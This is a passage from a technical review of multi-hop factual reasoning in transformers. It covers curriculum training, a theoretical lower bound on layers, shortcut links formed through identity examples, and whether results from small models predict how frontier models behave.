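Training on two-hop questions first, then adding three-hop and finally four-hop ones, cut the number of four-hop questions needed in the larger world from 100 times the base to 5 times. Mixing all the lengths from the start gave only modest gains. A natural corpus contains chains of many lengths in no particular order, so it may be closer to the mixed training.

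Yao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of layers L that a transformer needs for k hops in the worst case:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits of precision, d the width of the model and H its number of attention heads, and the proof assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the person in the question. For the smallest GPT-2 (d = 768, H = 12) at 16 bits, the denominator is about 1.2 million. The formula therefore requires only one layer for any chain of realistic length, so it can't explain why four hops are hard. The experiments are better evidence that depth matters. In the trained model, early layers handled the early bridge entities and later layers handled the later ones, so each hop used some of the model's layers.

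### Right answers without two steps

Invented facts rule out an answer that the model has read, but the model can still build a shortcut of its own. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, show this with a model too simple to reason in steps. It adds up one set of scores for each symbol in the question:

score of answer y = W(e1, y) + W(r1, y) + W(r2, y)

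W(x, y) is the score that symbol x gives to answer y. To answer correctly, the model needs a high W(e1, e3), which links the head entity directly to the answer, because it has no stage at which it finds the bridge entity e2 and then uses it to look up the answer. No training example contains both e1 and e3.

The link appears if the training data also includes the trivial examples mentioned earlier, which map each bridge entity to itself. For the invented chain, it works like this:

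1. The fact about Russ teaches the model to give "Hay" a high score when it sees "Russ".
2. The trivial example teaches it to give "Hay" a high score when it sees "Hay".
3. The fact about Hay teaches it to give "Showing" a high score when it sees "Hay".
4. "Russ" and "Hay" now both favour the answer "Hay". Training tends to find the simplest table that fits, in which similar rows share their other values too, so "Russ" also starts to favour "Showing".

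In full transformers, accuracy on unseen combinations was almost perfect when each head entity had one first-hop relation, and it fell steadily as that number rose to nine. The simple model's accuracy declined in much the same way, which suggests that the transformers relied on similar links. When Venuto and Venuto added the same trivial examples to their richer world, without any two-hop training questions, the model failed to combine facts at all.

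So a right answer about Russ proves that the model used both facts, but it may have joined them during training rather than while answering. Lin and colleagues also found that when they fine-tuned ordinary language models, correct two-hop answers correlated with a direct link from the head entity to the answer. Something similar could explain part of the 20% on questions like the one about Nadia's favourite language. Learning that she likes Scala may lead the model to associate her with everything it associates with Scala, including Odersky. A tester could check for this by changing the fact about the bridge entity afterwards, since a model relying on a direct link would keep giving the old answer.

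### From small models to frontier models

Frontier models' success on natural facts is consistent with the rule that a fact works as a second hop only after practice in that position. As noted in the discussion of SOCRATES, ordinary text often relies on a person's country without naming it. Models may therefore get a lot of practice using facts about well-known countries as second hops, but none with a fact they have read in only one kind of sentence.

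Several results suggest that the small experiments are relevant to larger models. The looped models improved on Wikidata text as well as on symbols. Shi found that after ordinary fine-tuning, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters could state many new facts but not use them as bridges. In Allen-Zhu's work, most predictions about competing designs from experiments on models with under 100 million parameters held up in models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on ordinary text. This is evidence that small experiments can show which design is better, but not that they can show how well a much larger model will perform.

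The main reason for doubt is model size. Karmim and colleagues tested models of 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters, which all scored 1% on held-out people, and argue that adding parameters cannot make up for a missing training signal. But even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards. In Shi's experiments, accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning was 30% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 38% for the 14-billion version, so size may help a little even when the training doesn't change.

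Frontier models also do things that the rule doesn't predict. Greenblatt's questions join facts that people seldom mention together, and GPT-6 Astra can follow some chains of four or five hops. These models may have second copies of many more facts, or they may have learned a more general method of look-up, which looping could make easier if Astra uses it. We can't tell from results on small models which explanation is right.

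The small experiments are therefore more useful for explaining why a particular fact fails to combine than for showing the limits of what models can do. The strongest model that Balesni and colleagues taught invented facts was GPT-4o, from 2024, and its failure to combine two of them is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Repeating the test on a current model, with some invented facts practised as second hops and others only stated, would show whether the rule still holds.
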